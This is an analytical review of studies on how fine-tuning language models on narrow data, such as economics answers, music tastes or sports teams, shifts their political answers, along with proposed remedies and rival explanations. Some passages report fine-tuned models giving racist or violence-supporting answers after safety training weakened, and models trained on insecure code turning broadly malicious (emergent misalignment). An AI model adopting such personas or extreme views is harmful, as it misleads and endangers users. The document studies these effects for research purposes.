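One explanation is that the model has a shared representation of left and right, as Zhang and colleagues believe. Another is that the same neurons would differ between any two fine-tuned versions of a model, whatever the subject. The score does not distinguish between these explanations, because it measures how much a neuron's activation differs and not what the neuron responds to. It also does not adjust for how much each neuron normally varies, so neurons with large activations will tend to score highly on every issue. The neurons' location does not distinguish between the explanations either, because small differences between two versions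 can accumulate from layer to layer and become largest near the top.

The best way to separate the explanations would be to train two versions of a model on a non-political contrast, such as formal and casual answers to cooking questions. If the method then selected mostly the same neurons, those neurons would not be specifically political. Zhang and colleagues report no such comparison in the 2025 version. They also do not describe which texts activate the neurons most strongly, whereas Tam did this for the features of an autoencoder.

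The copying experiment also needs a comparison with random neurons. Zhang and colleagues adapted their method from *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Jianhui Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which studied how models learn to avoid harmful answers. Chen and colleagues point out that copying a large enough share of neurons will always reproduce the trained model's behaviour. They therefore also copied random neurons, with the same number from each layer, and found no effect on safety. The 2025 version of the political study does not report doing this. Its general set of neurons is also nearly seven times the size of an issue-specific set, which could help explain why copying it has broader effects.

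In the safety study, the neurons identified for safety overlapped heavily with those for helpfulness, while those for reasoning were distinct. So the method doesn't select the same neurons after every kind of training. But safety and helpfulness are different goals, and the overlap suggests that the shared neurons may have a broad role in how a model responds to people. The "general political" neurons could have a similarly broad role, such as controlling how firmly a model states an opinion.

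A neuron can also affect political answers without being specifically political. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), training a model to prefer certain sports teams changed its answers to political questions but did not clearly shift them to the left or right.

The label "issue-specific" is doubtful too. The researchers' formula applies it to every neuron that was selected for an issue and isn't in the general set, so a neuron selected for five of the six issues would count as specific to each of the five.

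### Freezing neurons to limit the spread

If the general neurons cause the spread, a developer should be able to reduce it by freezing them. Zhang and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning the models on right-leaning answers about one issue while freezing the weights that carry the general neurons' output to the rest of the model. The other neurons could change as usual. A frozen neuron can still become more or less active because its inputs may change.

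They measured the spread by squaring the shift in the bias score on each of the five untrained issues, averaging the squares and taking the square root. A result of 0 means that the score didn't shift on any of those issues. GPT-4o mini graded the answers and had to label each one left or right, with no neutral option, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those of Chen and colleagues. The table averages the results over the six trained issues.

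| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.51 |

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a reduction of about 20%. For three of the models, that figure matches the drop in the score, about 0.2 points. As a share of the original spread, however, the reduction is between 33% and 40%. Most of the spread remains, so the general neurons can't be the only way that training on one issue affects others.

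Freezing random neurons as a control didn't help, so freezing just any 4% of the model doesn't have the same effect. However, the researchers chose the general neurons because they differed most between trained versions of the model. Freezing the neurons that change most might limit the effects of any training, political or not.

Zhang and colleagues can reasonably reply that freezing reduced the shift on other issues but not on the trained issue, whereas weaker training should have reduced both. But ordinary training may have been more than enough to move the model as far to the right as it went on the trained issue, in which case somewhat weaker training would have moved it just as far. A fairer test would reduce the number of examples in ordinary training until the shift on other issues matched that of the frozen model, then compare the two models on the trained issue. If the frozen model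 had moved further on that issue, freezing would be limiting the spread in a way that weaker training cannot.

Freezing more neurons limited the spread less effectively. When Llama 3.1 8B trained on crime, the spread was 0.85 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.43 with the 5% cut-off and 0.70 with a 25% cut-off. The researchers attribute the increase to the looser cut-off separating general from issue-specific neurons less precisely. But the larger frozen set should contain the smaller one, so the neurons thought to be responsible for the spread would still have been frozen. More likely, the model still had to learn the right-leaning answers and did so by changing its remaining neurons in ways that affected other issues. If so, political information is not confined to a fixed set of neurons that a developer can freeze.

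The remedy also takes a lot of work, because a developer has to train left-leaning and right-leaning versions on all six issues before knowing which neurons to freeze. Zhang and colleagues tested it only on political questions, so it might not prevent the shifts in cultural taste that Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) report in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* after training GPT-4.1 on questions and answers about economics.

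## Training on economics, music and workplace advice

Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 right-leaning answers about economics, and its answers shifted to the right on many other subjects, including food and shopping. Left-leaning answers to the same 200 questions shifted it to the left. The experiment is the most direct test so far of whether political training spreads to non-political topics. The shifts on everyday subjects were smaller than those on political subjects, and the rightward everyday shifts nearly disappeared when the training answers were in ChatGPT's usual tone. Most of the results come from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that is now well behind the newest ones.

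### Different answers to the same questions

One economics question is what determines the best tax base. The right-leaning answer recommends low rates and taxes on consumption, the left-leaning answer recommends taxing capital income and wealth, and a balanced answer weighs efficiency against fairness. All three are in dry academic prose. The researchers produced the right-leaning answers by telling a language model to write as an economist who emphasises market efficiency.

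They kept each dataset to its own subject with keyword filters and a manual review. The published examples from the economics data name no party or politician, and the answers are defensible enough to pass automated moderation. They are still political in one sense, because taxation is a policy question. The other datasets are further from politics:

| Subject | Questions | Versions of the answers |
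|---|---|---|
| Economics | 200 | Right, left, balanced |
| Business and finance | 62 | Right, left, balanced |
| Personnel advice | 50 | Left only |
| Musical taste | 100 | Right (mostly country), left (mostly pop, indie and hip-hop) |
| Judging music | 150 | Classical snob, open to all music |

The business questions cover tasks such as forecasting revenue and setting prices, which a company might want a model to learn. The researchers also collected training text from the public FAQ, primer and glossary pages of think tanks, including the conservative Heritage Foundation and the left-leaning Center for American Progress.

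They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each version. Training went through the examples four times and updated the weights after every example. Judging by the token counts the researchers report, each musical-taste dataset contained only about 5,000 tokens, or a few pages of text.

For economics and music, the researchers also rewrote the answers in the friendly style of ChatGPT without changing their content, so any difference between the two results must come from the tone.

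### Breadth and amplification

The test had about 500 prompts, and GPT-4.1 itself graded the answers. It gave each one a lean score from 0 (strongly right-leaning) to 1 (strongly left-leaning), with 0.5 as neutral. A positive shift here therefore means a move to the left, the reverse of the scales in most of the earlier studies. The shift for one prompt is:

shift = (average score of the fine-tuned model's answers) − (average score of the original model's answers)

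Suppose the prompt asks for a holiday suggestion, and each model answers it five times. The original model's answers score 0.52, 0.50, 0.55, 0.51 and 0.52, which average 0.52. The fine-tuned model's answers score 0.40, 0.35, 0.45, 0.38 and 0.42, which average 0.40. The shift is 0.40 − 0.52 = −0.12, a move to the right. If two other prompts in the same category have shifts of 0 and −0.09, the category's shift is the average of the three, −0.07.

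"Breadth" is the range of categories whose shift differs significantly from zero. To test a category, the researchers drew 10,000 random samples of its prompts, allowing repeats, and recalculated the shift for each sample. They counted the category as shifted if the middle 95% of the results were all on the same side of zero.

"Amplification" is how much further fine-tuning moves the model than few-shot prompting does. If fine-tuning moved the holiday category by −0.07, and showing the original model five of the training examples in its prompt moved it by −0.02, the amplification would be −0.05.

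The significance test accounts for differences between prompts but not between training runs. The researchers trained one model on each version of the data, and a second run on the same data might have produced somewhat different shifts.

### Shifts on political and cultural subjects

The table gives the shifts for the models trained on academic answers about economics.

| Subject | Right-leaning training | Left-leaning training | Balanced training |
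|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment and nature | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Non-Western politics | −0.23 | +0.20 | −0.04 |
| Education | −0.21 | +0.19 | −0.06 |
| History before 1900 | −0.20 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Personal relationships | −0.19 | +0.15 | −0.03 |
| Science and technology | −0.18 | +0.21 | −0.04 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Moral questions | −0.15 | +0.16 | −0.03 |
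| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |

Every shift is statistically significant and in the expected direction. Across these ten categories, the shifts average about 0.20 on each side. The researchers report slightly smaller overall averages, −0.186 and +0.168, probably because those cover a slightly different set of questions.

These effects are large compared with the change on economics itself. On new economics questions, the right-leaning model moved by −0.26 and the left-leaning one by +0.24, so most of the shift carried over to subjects that the training answers never mentioned. Chen and colleagues found something similar for political issues, but their test required the model to take an ideological position, while many of the prompts here do not mention politics.

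### Food, shopping and leisure

The researchers chose the categories by hand, without a strict definition of "non-political", to vary in how close they were to the training subject. They grouped eight of the categories as everyday preferences. They also wrote 46 control questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. The table gives the results for both tones of the economics answers and for the business advice.

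| Subject | Academic, right | Academic, left | ChatGPT tone, right | ChatGPT tone, left | Business, right | Business, left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work and education | −0.20 | +0.20 | −0.08 | +0.11 | −0.11 | +0.11 |
| Consumer preferences | −0.18 | +0.16 | −0.06 | +0.11 | −0.12 | +0.11 |
| Taste and values | −0.18 | +0.14 | −0.05 | +0.09 | −0.09 | +0.09 |
| Daily life | −0.12 | +0.07 | −0.01 | +0.04 | −0.09 | +0.01 |
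| Food and drink | −0.11 | +0.14 | −0.03 | +0.07 | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| Social norms | −0.10 | +0.12 | +0.02 | +0.07 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Technology habits | −0.08 | +0.12 | −0.01 | +0.07 | −0.03 | +0.07 |
| Leisure and aesthetics | −0.05 | +0.13 | +0.01 | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.06 |
| Control questions | −0.02 | +0.05 | 0.00 | +0.02 | 0.00 | +0.03 |

With academic answers, the shifts on everyday topics average about 0.13 in each direction, roughly two-thirds the size of the shifts on the ten subjects above. All are statistically significant except the left-leaning model's shift on daily life. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* likewise reports that shifts from liberal and conservative training shrink as the questions get further from the training subject.

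For food and drink, the shifts were −0.11 and +0.14, so the two trained models ended up a quarter of the scale apart. Graham and colleagues mention holiday planning among the everyday subjects that shifted, but do not score it separately.

Answers to the control questions shifted much less, but the left-leaning model's shift of +0.05 was statistically significant. The right-leaning model's shift on leisure was the same size (−0.05), so it is weak evidence of a political effect. The shifts on food and shopping are too large to dismiss in this way.

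The balanced version is a better control for style because it taught the model the same subject in the same academic tone. None of its everyday categories moved by more than 0.01, so the tone alone doesn't cause the everyday shifts. Tone does seem to affect how far a political slant spreads, though. When the right-leaning answers were in ChatGPT's tone, the average everyday shift shrank to about −0.03, and only the categories for work, shopping and taste clearly moved. The left-leaning shift shrank less, to about +0.08. Most companies that fine-tune a chatbot want it to sound like an assistant, so these smaller figures are probably the better guide to what would happen in practice.

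It is also unclear what changed in the answers. The grading instructions count an emphasis on individual responsibility, tradition or free markets as right-leaning, and an emphasis on systemic causes, regulation or social change as left-leaning. An answer about dinner could score further to the right because the model recommended steak instead of tofu, or because it recommended the same meal but praised it as traditional and good value. Only the first would be a change of taste, like the different lists of cities Tam's model produced when Tam steered it left and right.

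### From music to politics

The music experiments test spread in the opposite direction, from a non-political taste to political subjects. Training on answers from a fan of country music moved the model by −0.30 on criminal justice, −0.31 on the environment and −0.32 on education. The shift on criminal justice is almost the same as the one from right-leaning economics, with about a tenth as much text. Training on answers from a fan of pop, indie and hip-hop moved the model by +0.20, +0.13 and +0.18 on the same subjects. The split between left and right is much clearer in these experiments than in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*.

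However, the researchers wrote the music answers to convey a whole person, in one case a conservative, working-class American. Asked what to play for children, that person recommends Johnny Cash and Willie Nelson, but also wants "lyrics that aren't filthy". The left-leaning persona suggests a range of artists and letting the children "sort it out". These answers also express views about raising children, so the experiment does not show that liking Johnny Cash is enough to move a model to the right. A cleaner test would change only the artists' names.

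The effects on everyday subjects were uneven. The country-music model moved by −0.18 on daily life but only −0.06 on food, which was not quite significant. The other model moved by an average of +0.03 across the eight everyday categories, compared with +0.15 across the ten political and cultural ones.

The data on judging music produced a less consistent political pattern. Training on the classical snob's answers moved the model to the right on personal relationships and social norms (both −0.19), but slightly to the left on the environment (+0.08) and non-Western politics (+0.10). The open-minded answers moved it to the left in every category. Graham and colleagues suggest that a snobbish music professor is not clearly right-wing.

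### Business and personnel advice

A company is more likely to fine-tune a model on its own advice than on essays about tax. The researchers compared the overall average shift from each of these datasets with the shift from the economics answers that leaned the same way:

| Training data | Average shift | Share of the economics shift |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning business advice | −0.14 | 73% |
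| Left-leaning business advice | +0.13 | 78% |
| Personnel advice | +0.15 | 90% |

Training on the business advice produced shifts on everyday subjects that averaged about 0.07 in each direction, roughly half the size of those from the academic economics answers. The shifts on food were −0.07 and +0.10. The right-leaning version of the advice had no significant effect on social norms or technology habits.

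Graham and colleagues describe the political slant in these datasets as incidental to the task. That is fair for much of the business advice but less so for the personnel data. When a manager in one example asks about requiring everyone to return to the office five days a week, the answer includes a warning that this would fall hardest on carers, disabled employees and women. The researchers deliberately wrote these answers to explain individual problems as systemic ones, one of the features that count as left-leaning under the grading instructions. A model that had learned only this habit would score further to the left on many subjects. The personnel data also had no balanced or right-leaning version for comparison.

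Training a model on 50 polished, professional answers can shift its politics, but this doesn't mean that any 50 answers about personnel would do so.

### Turning left or right

The researchers asked the models 160 two-answer questions about physical directions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork, and repeated each question 50 times. The table shows how often each model chose the first direction in the pair.

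| Choice | Original model | Right-leaning economics | Left-leaning economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, not left | 44.5% | 49.0% | 36.1% |
| Clockwise, not anticlockwise | 58.5% | 63.3% | 52.5% |
| Starboard, not port | 46.8% | 58.0% | 46.1% |
| East, not west | 50.0% | 49.7% | 49.9% |

Which way to turn at a fork in the road is not a political question, so these are clear examples of spread to a non-political topic. They also show that some spread may be shallow. The political right shares its name with a direction, and "starboard" and "clockwise" are related to that direction. Preferences for east and west, which have no such link to the names of the political sides, did not change. The training seems to have made the model slightly more likely to choose anything connected with the word "right", which is different from giving it conservative tastes.

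The effect is also small. The right-leaning model still turned left slightly more often than right.

### Training compared with prompting

For the few-shot comparison, the researchers put five training examples in the original model's prompt and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on every topic, "not just economics". They included that instruction to give prompting a fair chance. They ran the test with five random sets of examples and averaged the results. The training figures below differ from the earlier ones because they come from a separate run.

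| Subject | Right, prompted | Right, trained | Left, prompted | Left, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New economics questions | −0.21 | −0.26 | +0.17 | +0.24 |
| Criminal justice | +0.07 | −0.28 | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| Environment and nature | −0.08 | −0.32 | +0.13 | +0.18 |
| Health and medicine | 0.00 | −0.13 | +0.19 | +0.23 |
| Cultural taste | −0.03 | −0.14 | +0.14 | +0.21 |

On economics, prompting had most of the effect of training. Across the ten political and cultural categories, the left-leaning examples moved the prompted model by an average of +0.15, about three-quarters of the effect of training, but the right-leaning examples moved it by only −0.01.

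Graham and colleagues conclude that few-shot prompting reveals the direction of a shift before a developer pays for training. This held for left-leaning data, but for right-leaning data the check gave almost no warning outside economics, and on criminal justice the prompted model moved the wrong way. One possible reason is that the instruction to show a consistent perspective made GPT-4.1 express more of its own mildly left-leaning views, which cancelled out the effect of the examples.

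The comparison also uses 200 examples for training but only five for prompting. The full economics dataset has roughly 46,000 tokens, which would fit in a GPT-4.1 prompt. Putting all 200 examples in the prompt would show how much of the gap comes from changing the weights and how much from seeing more examples. The researchers varied the prompting method in other ways, such as presenting the examples as earlier turns in the conversation, and each variant fell short of training by a similar amount.

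### Extreme answers

Some of the fine-tuned models also expressed extreme views, including racist claims and support for political violence. The researchers measured this with 85 prompts about extreme right-wing views and 85 about extreme left-wing ones. A grader scored each answer from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1 (fully extreme).

| Training data | Right-wing prompts | Left-wing prompts |
|---|---|---|
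| None (original model) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Country music | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Pop, indie and hip-hop | 0.28 | 0.40 |

These scores are poor evidence of an ideological shift. Training on right-leaning economics increased extreme left-wing answers as much as extreme right-wing ones, and balanced economics increased right-wing answers by the same amount. Many of the prompts push the model towards an extreme position, so a model that had become more willing to go along with its user would score highly on both the left-wing and right-wing sets. Graham and colleagues cite research showing that almost any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, which would have this effect.

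The researchers therefore looked separately at eight non-leading prompts, which only ask what the model thinks about a group or topic, such as immigrants. The original model and the model trained on balanced economics gave no extreme answers in 20 attempts at each prompt. The right-leaning economics model gave extreme answers 28% of the time, the country-music model 51%, and the left-leaning economics model 1%.

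This is much stronger evidence that the slant of the data matters. But most of the eight prompts concern race, religion, gender or sexuality, where extreme right-wing views are perhaps more likely to appear than extreme left-wing ones. If some prompts had been about landlords or billionaires, the left-leaning model might have given extreme answers more often. Tone mattered here too, because rewriting the right-leaning economics answers in ChatGPT's style reduced the rate from 28% to 2%. With only eight prompts, the percentages are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the right-leaning economics model runs from 7% to 48%.

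### Other graders

GPT-4.1 graded its own answers and those of its fine-tuned copies. To check whether this affected the results, the researchers had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash regrade all of the economics and business models' answers. Across the 171 combinations of model and category, the shifts measured by the new graders correlated with the original ones at 0.98 to 0.99. The new graders also agreed with GPT-4.1 on the direction of at least 97% of the 121 shifts that were significant under its grading.

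The graders agreed less on the size of the shifts. With GPT-4o as grader, the average shift across the ten political and cultural categories was −0.14 for the right-leaning model and +0.24 for the left-leaning model. With Claude Sonnet 5, the averages were −0.21 and +0.15. The similar size of the left and right shifts under GPT-4.1 is therefore partly due to the choice of grader.

All of the graders used the same instructions, so their agreement shows that they applied this definition of left and right consistently, but not that the definition is good, particularly outside the United States.

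### Forced choices

Another check used no grader. The researchers turned questions from the main test into 159 choices between a right-leaning answer and a left-leaning one, and the model replied with a single letter. At first they always listed the right-leaning answer as option A. They later repeated the test with the order reversed, which changed the results considerably. The table shows how often each model picked the left-leaning answer.

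| Model | Right-leaning answer first | Left-leaning answer first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61% | 78% | 70% |
| Right-leaning economics | 23% | 62% | 42% |
| Balanced economics | 61% | 58% | 59% |
| Left-leaning economics | 84% | 87% | 86% |

The right-leaning model had developed a strong preference for the first option, and its usual answer changed on 40% of the questions when the options were reordered. The original test therefore overstated its shift as 38 percentage points instead of 27. After the correction, the right-leaning and left-leaning models were still far apart, and they also differed on non-political subjects. On questions of cultural taste, the right-leaning model chose the left-leaning answer 45% of the time, compared with 61% for the original model and 80% for the left-leaning model.

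This is good evidence that the training changes what a model chooses as well as how it writes. However, the forced choices had no separate categories for food, daily life or leisure, so the results for those subjects depend on the graders. Forced choices between two holiday destinations or two dinners would be easy to add.

### A survey of Americans

The researchers also used OpinionsQA, a set of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. For each question, they compared the probabilities the model gave the options with the answers Democrats and Republicans gave. They scored how closely the model matched each party, where 1 is a perfect match, and subtracted the Republican score from the Democratic one.

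The original model scored +0.047, slightly closer to Democrats. Training on right-leaning economics lowered the score to +0.008, and training on left-leaning economics raised it to +0.072. The musical-taste datasets had larger effects. The score was −0.058 after training on country and +0.076 after training on pop, indie and hip-hop.

These movements are measured on a different scale from the much larger shifts of 0.20 in the main test, so their sizes aren't comparable. The survey score can never exceed the average distance between the two parties' answers, and Democrats and Republicans answer many of the questions similarly.

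After training on right-leaning economics, the model's resemblance to Republicans rose from 0.662 to 0.703, while its resemblance to Democrats stayed at about 0.71. The training made the model more politically balanced on this measure, because it had started closer to Democrats. The change varied by subject. In the 2020 survey on guns, the model trained on left-leaning economics scored +0.21 and the one trained on right-leaning economics scored −0.03, but the two scored almost the same on race, automation and trust in science.

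### Balanced data and a second model

Training on balanced economics answers shifted GPT-4.1's scores to the right by an average of 0.05 across the ten political and cultural categories. Graham and colleagues infer that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications for the model. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4.1 started slightly left of neutral and the balanced answers moved it closer to the middle. On new economics questions, for example, the original model scored 0.54, where 0.5 is neutral.

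The balanced model is arguably a better baseline for measuring the effect of a slant, because it had the same kind of training without one. Relative to that baseline, training on right-leaning answers moved the model by about −0.15 and training on left-leaning answers by about +0.25. The everyday results hardly change, because training did not shift the balanced model's everyday answers.

The same problem is more serious in the replication on Gemma 3 12B, a smaller open model from Google. Training on right-leaning economics answers moved it by −0.04, and training on left-leaning ones moved it by +0.09. Balanced answers moved it by −0.06, further right than the right-leaning answers. The replication therefore supports the leftward effect but provides little evidence that right-leaning answers push a model to the right. On cultural taste, the right-leaning version moved Gemma by only −0.01.

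The forced choices gave a clearer result for Gemma. The original model picked the left-leaning answer 39% of the time. This changed to 21% after right-leaning training, 32% after balanced training and 46% after left-leaning training. The researchers trained Gemma with a different method, adjusting a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, so its smaller shifts may be unrelated to the model's size.

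A related experiment suggests the effect extends beyond politics. Training GPT-4.1 on accurate food-safety advice written in the tone of a wellness magazine made its answers about pet care and gardening more credulous. However, its answers to the control questions also shifted, by 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Mixing in general data

The researchers tested only one remedy, adding ordinary examples to the training data. They combined the 200 economics answers with 200 answers about programming, productivity and practical tasks, then trained GPT-4.1 in the same way as before.

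This nearly eliminated the rightward shift, which shrank from −0.20 to −0.02 on average across the ten political and cultural categories. Only the environment (−0.10) and science (−0.04) still moved significantly. The mixture also removed about two-thirds of the increase in extreme answers to the right-wing prompts. But it only halved the average leftward shift, from +0.20 to +0.10, and all ten categories still moved significantly. The leftward shift in cultural taste, the category closest to everyday preferences, shrank from +0.20 to +0.04.

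Graham and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4.1's existing left lean. In their explanation, the general examples help the model return to its usual views, which are closer to the left-leaning answers. The general examples might also have reduced the shifts by restoring the model's normal tone, since the economics answers had weaker effects when written in ChatGPT's style. Mixing the same general examples with economics answers already in that style would show whether the general examples reduce the shifts for any other reason.

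An equal mixture might help less with a larger set of slanted answers. Chen and colleagues used five times as many, which still shifted a model even when diluted much more heavily. A developer would therefore need to test the finished model on the subjects its users ask about. Standard ability tests would not reveal the problem, since all of the models trained on economics, music or workplace advice scored within one percentage point of the original on a set of school mathematics problems.

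## Rival explanations of the shifts after narrow training

Fine-tuning on a few hundred answers about economics or music can move a model's politics left or right, but nobody has established why. The model may infer what kind of person would give those answers and answer other questions as that person. Training might also strengthen political features that overlap with the trained ones, reinforce links between particular words, or merely make the model less neutral and more erratic. I think an inferred person or overlapping features produce most shifts with a clear direction. Weakened neutrality better explains two experiments in which political answers changed in ways the training data did not predict.

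### Favourite sports teams

In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Owen Terry trained one copy of Qwen 2.5 32B to name favourite teams from the American South (99 examples) and another to name teams from coastal states (98 examples). Every example asked the same question and gave only a team's name as the answer, such as "Clemson football". Terry predicted that the Southern model would become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal.

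The test had nine questions, chosen in advance, that asked the model to rate something from 0 to 9, such as its support for gay marriage, abortion, the Second Amendment or ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Terry used the probabilities of the five most likely replies instead of collecting many separate answers. Before training, the model put more than 95% of the probability on a single rating for eight of the nine questions. After training, both copies spread the probability over several ratings, and their new ratings were similar on most questions. Both became more supportive of the Second Amendment, a conservative shift, but also more supportive of abortion.

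Randomness alone could produce some of these changes. If a share n of the model's ratings became random, spread evenly from 0 to 9, its average rating would be:

new average = (1 − n) × old rating + n × 4.5

The original model almost always rated its support for gay marriage 9. If 20% of its ratings became random, the average would fall to 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 8.1, which would look like a move to the right even though the model had not acquired a conservative opinion. The same randomness would only lower a rating of 5 to 4.9. The original model rated its support for ICE 5, yet both trained copies often rated it 0, so randomness alone does not explain their shift.

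Terry suggests that the training may have taught the models to express opinions at all. The original model tends to respond that, as an AI, it has no opinions, whereas the training examples contain only firm preferences. A model that has learned to express opinions might move towards the ends of the scale, whichever teams it learned to support.

The models' explanations of their ratings show little sign of a consistent new outlook. Terry inserted some of the most unusual ratings into the conversation as the model's own reply, then asked the model 50 times to explain each one. In some explanations of a rating of 1 for gay marriage, the Southern model wrote that it opposed gay marriage. In others, it wrote that it had meant to answer 9, or called marriage equality a basic human right. The coastal model's explanations were even less coherent, such as "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient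 selection" for a rating of 9 for abortion.

### Film reviews, mathematics and scientific papers

Training on neutral data can also change political scores. For *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025), Kamal and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on four ordinary tasks, using one dataset they considered neutral and one with political content for each task. They then gave every version the Political Compass Test, whose economic and social scales each run from −10 to 10. The table shows the average size of the shift for one task per model. It omits the direction because the article does not define the sign of its differences.

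| Model and task | Neutral data | Social shift | Economic shift | Political data | Social shift | Economic shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, classification | Film reviews | 0.35 | 0.01 | News articles | 2.00 | 1.49 |
| Llama 3 8B, answering questions | Mathematics | 0.72 | 3.20 | Political questions | 1.57 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B, summarization | Scientific papers | 2.24 | 4.28 | Political news | 0.94 | 2.36 |
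| Falcon 3 7B, summarization | Scientific papers | 0.39 | 0.01 | Political news | 0.26 | 0.86 |

Training Llama on mathematics moved its economic score by 3.20 points, which is hard to explain as a change of political opinion. Across all models, tasks and scales, neutral data produced a significant shift in 26 of 32 comparisons, and political data did so in 24. Kamal and colleagues conclude that the political content of the data makes no difference.

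That conclusion goes too far, because two datasets can both produce significant shifts and still leave the model with different scores. On the social scale, the versions trained on neutral and political data differed significantly in 13 of the 15 comparisons the article lists. For Llama, general conversations and political conversations moved the social score in opposite directions, by 0.77 and 1.48 points. The political datasets were also not meant to favour one side, so the experiment does not test whether a left or right slant matters.

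Some of the differences may come from chance variation between training runs. Kamal and colleagues trained models from three random starting points on one dataset, but they report only how well those models summarized papers. The models' political scores would have shown how much runs on identical data can differ.

### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations predict different patterns:

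| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Inferred person | The answers fit one recognizable character, even where that character's views cross party lines |
| Overlapping features | A subject shifts more if its features were already close to the trained ones |
| Word association | Shifts follow particular words and weaken when the same ideas appear in different words |
| Weakened neutrality | Left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral data have similar effects |

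More than one explanation may be true of the same model. A small dataset could make a model more opinionated and also push its opinions in a particular direction.

### An inferred person

The best evidence that models can infer a character from narrow data comes from outside politics. Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Insecure code shares little vocabulary with, say, bad marriage advice, but the same malicious character might produce both.

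Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such a character inside the model. They used sparse autoencoders to compare activations before and after fine-tuning, and found several features that seemed to represent misaligned characters. One "toxic persona" feature controlled the behaviour most strongly, and they could use it to predict whether a model would become misaligned. Further training on just a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

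Nobody has yet found an equivalent feature for the political shifts. Graham and colleagues think their results are partly due to an inferred persona, but they base this on reading the models' answers. Their right-leaning economics model engaged with claims about race and intelligence when the question sounded academic, but resisted conspiracy theories. A model trained on pseudoscientific food-safety advice endorsed anti-mainstream claims from both the left and the right. These patterns seem to fit the personas of an economist and a wellness enthusiast better than two positions on a left-right scale.

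Graham and colleagues also gave their models the Wahl-O-Mat, a German government agency's questionnaire that compares people's answers to 38 policy statements with the parties' positions. The original GPT-4.1 agreed most with the Greens (86%) and least with the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the German parliament (24%). After training on country music, it agreed 18% with the Greens and 89% with the AfD. A model could answer this way without having seen anything about Germany in the training examples if it had inferred a deeply conservative character, or if the training had strengthened a general right-wing feature.

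One result from Graham and colleagues counts against the idea. They told the original model to be an economist who emphasizes market efficiency, the same description they had used to generate the right-leaning answers. This changed the model's tone a great deal, but it changed its politics less coherently than the example answers did. If the model only needed to adopt the right character, naming that character should have worked better. However, the description mentions only economics, so it may have led the model to imitate a typical academic, while the answers suggested someone with more definite politics.

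The explanation can also fit almost any result, because a researcher who has seen a model's answers can nearly always describe a person who might have given them. For example, Graham and colleagues explained the classical-music model's mixed results with the character of a snobbish professor, who would have fitted consistently right-leaning answers equally well. Researchers could test the explanation much more strictly by asking people to predict the character's answers before testing the model.

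### Why a model might learn more than it needs to

A model could in principle learn to prefer country music and change nothing else. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that a model can learn to misbehave on one subject only, but they had to add a penalty for departing from the original model's output probabilities. Ordinary training tends to produce general misbehaviour instead, because it fits the training examples more closely and holds up better when the model is disturbed.

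The same might apply to politics. A model might reproduce 100 answers more easily by adopting the outlook of a conservative country fan than by learning a separate preference for each artist. To check, researchers could train a country-music model with the same penalty and see whether it fits the music answers less well.

Training does not always change a model's behaviour broadly, though. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic is trying to produce the sort of broad change that the fine-tuning experiments produced by accident.

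The difference may lie in the rest of the training data. A model fine-tuned on nothing but country-music answers has no examples that contradict the new character, whereas a company trains its models on many subjects and styles. Adding general-purpose answers weakened the economics effects too, which fits this explanation. Researchers are also more likely to publish an experiment when narrow training has a surprising effect than when it has none, so broad shifts may seem more common than they are.

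### Overlapping features

Training on one subject could also shift a model's responses on others without the model representing any person. Under the superposition hypothesis, some features have overlapping directions. Suppose a model had only two activation numbers, with fondness for country music in the direction (1, 0) and support for strict parenting in the direction (0.6, 0.8). Training that adds 0.5 along the music direction would also add 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 along the parenting direction, even if no training example mentioned parenting.

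Minegishi and colleagues (2026) attribute emergent misalignment to this mechanism, according to Graham and colleagues, who also cite research showing that correlations in the training data determine which features interfere. If people who write about country music also tend to write about strict parenting, the two features might overlap for much the same reason that "latte" is near "liberal" in word vectors. On this account, the political shifts result directly from associations in ordinary text.

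If overlap were the whole explanation, one would expect openly political training to shift political answers the most. But the think-tank texts that Graham and colleagues collected had a much weaker effect than the music answers:

| Subject tested | Right-leaning think tanks | Country music |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.08 | −0.30 |
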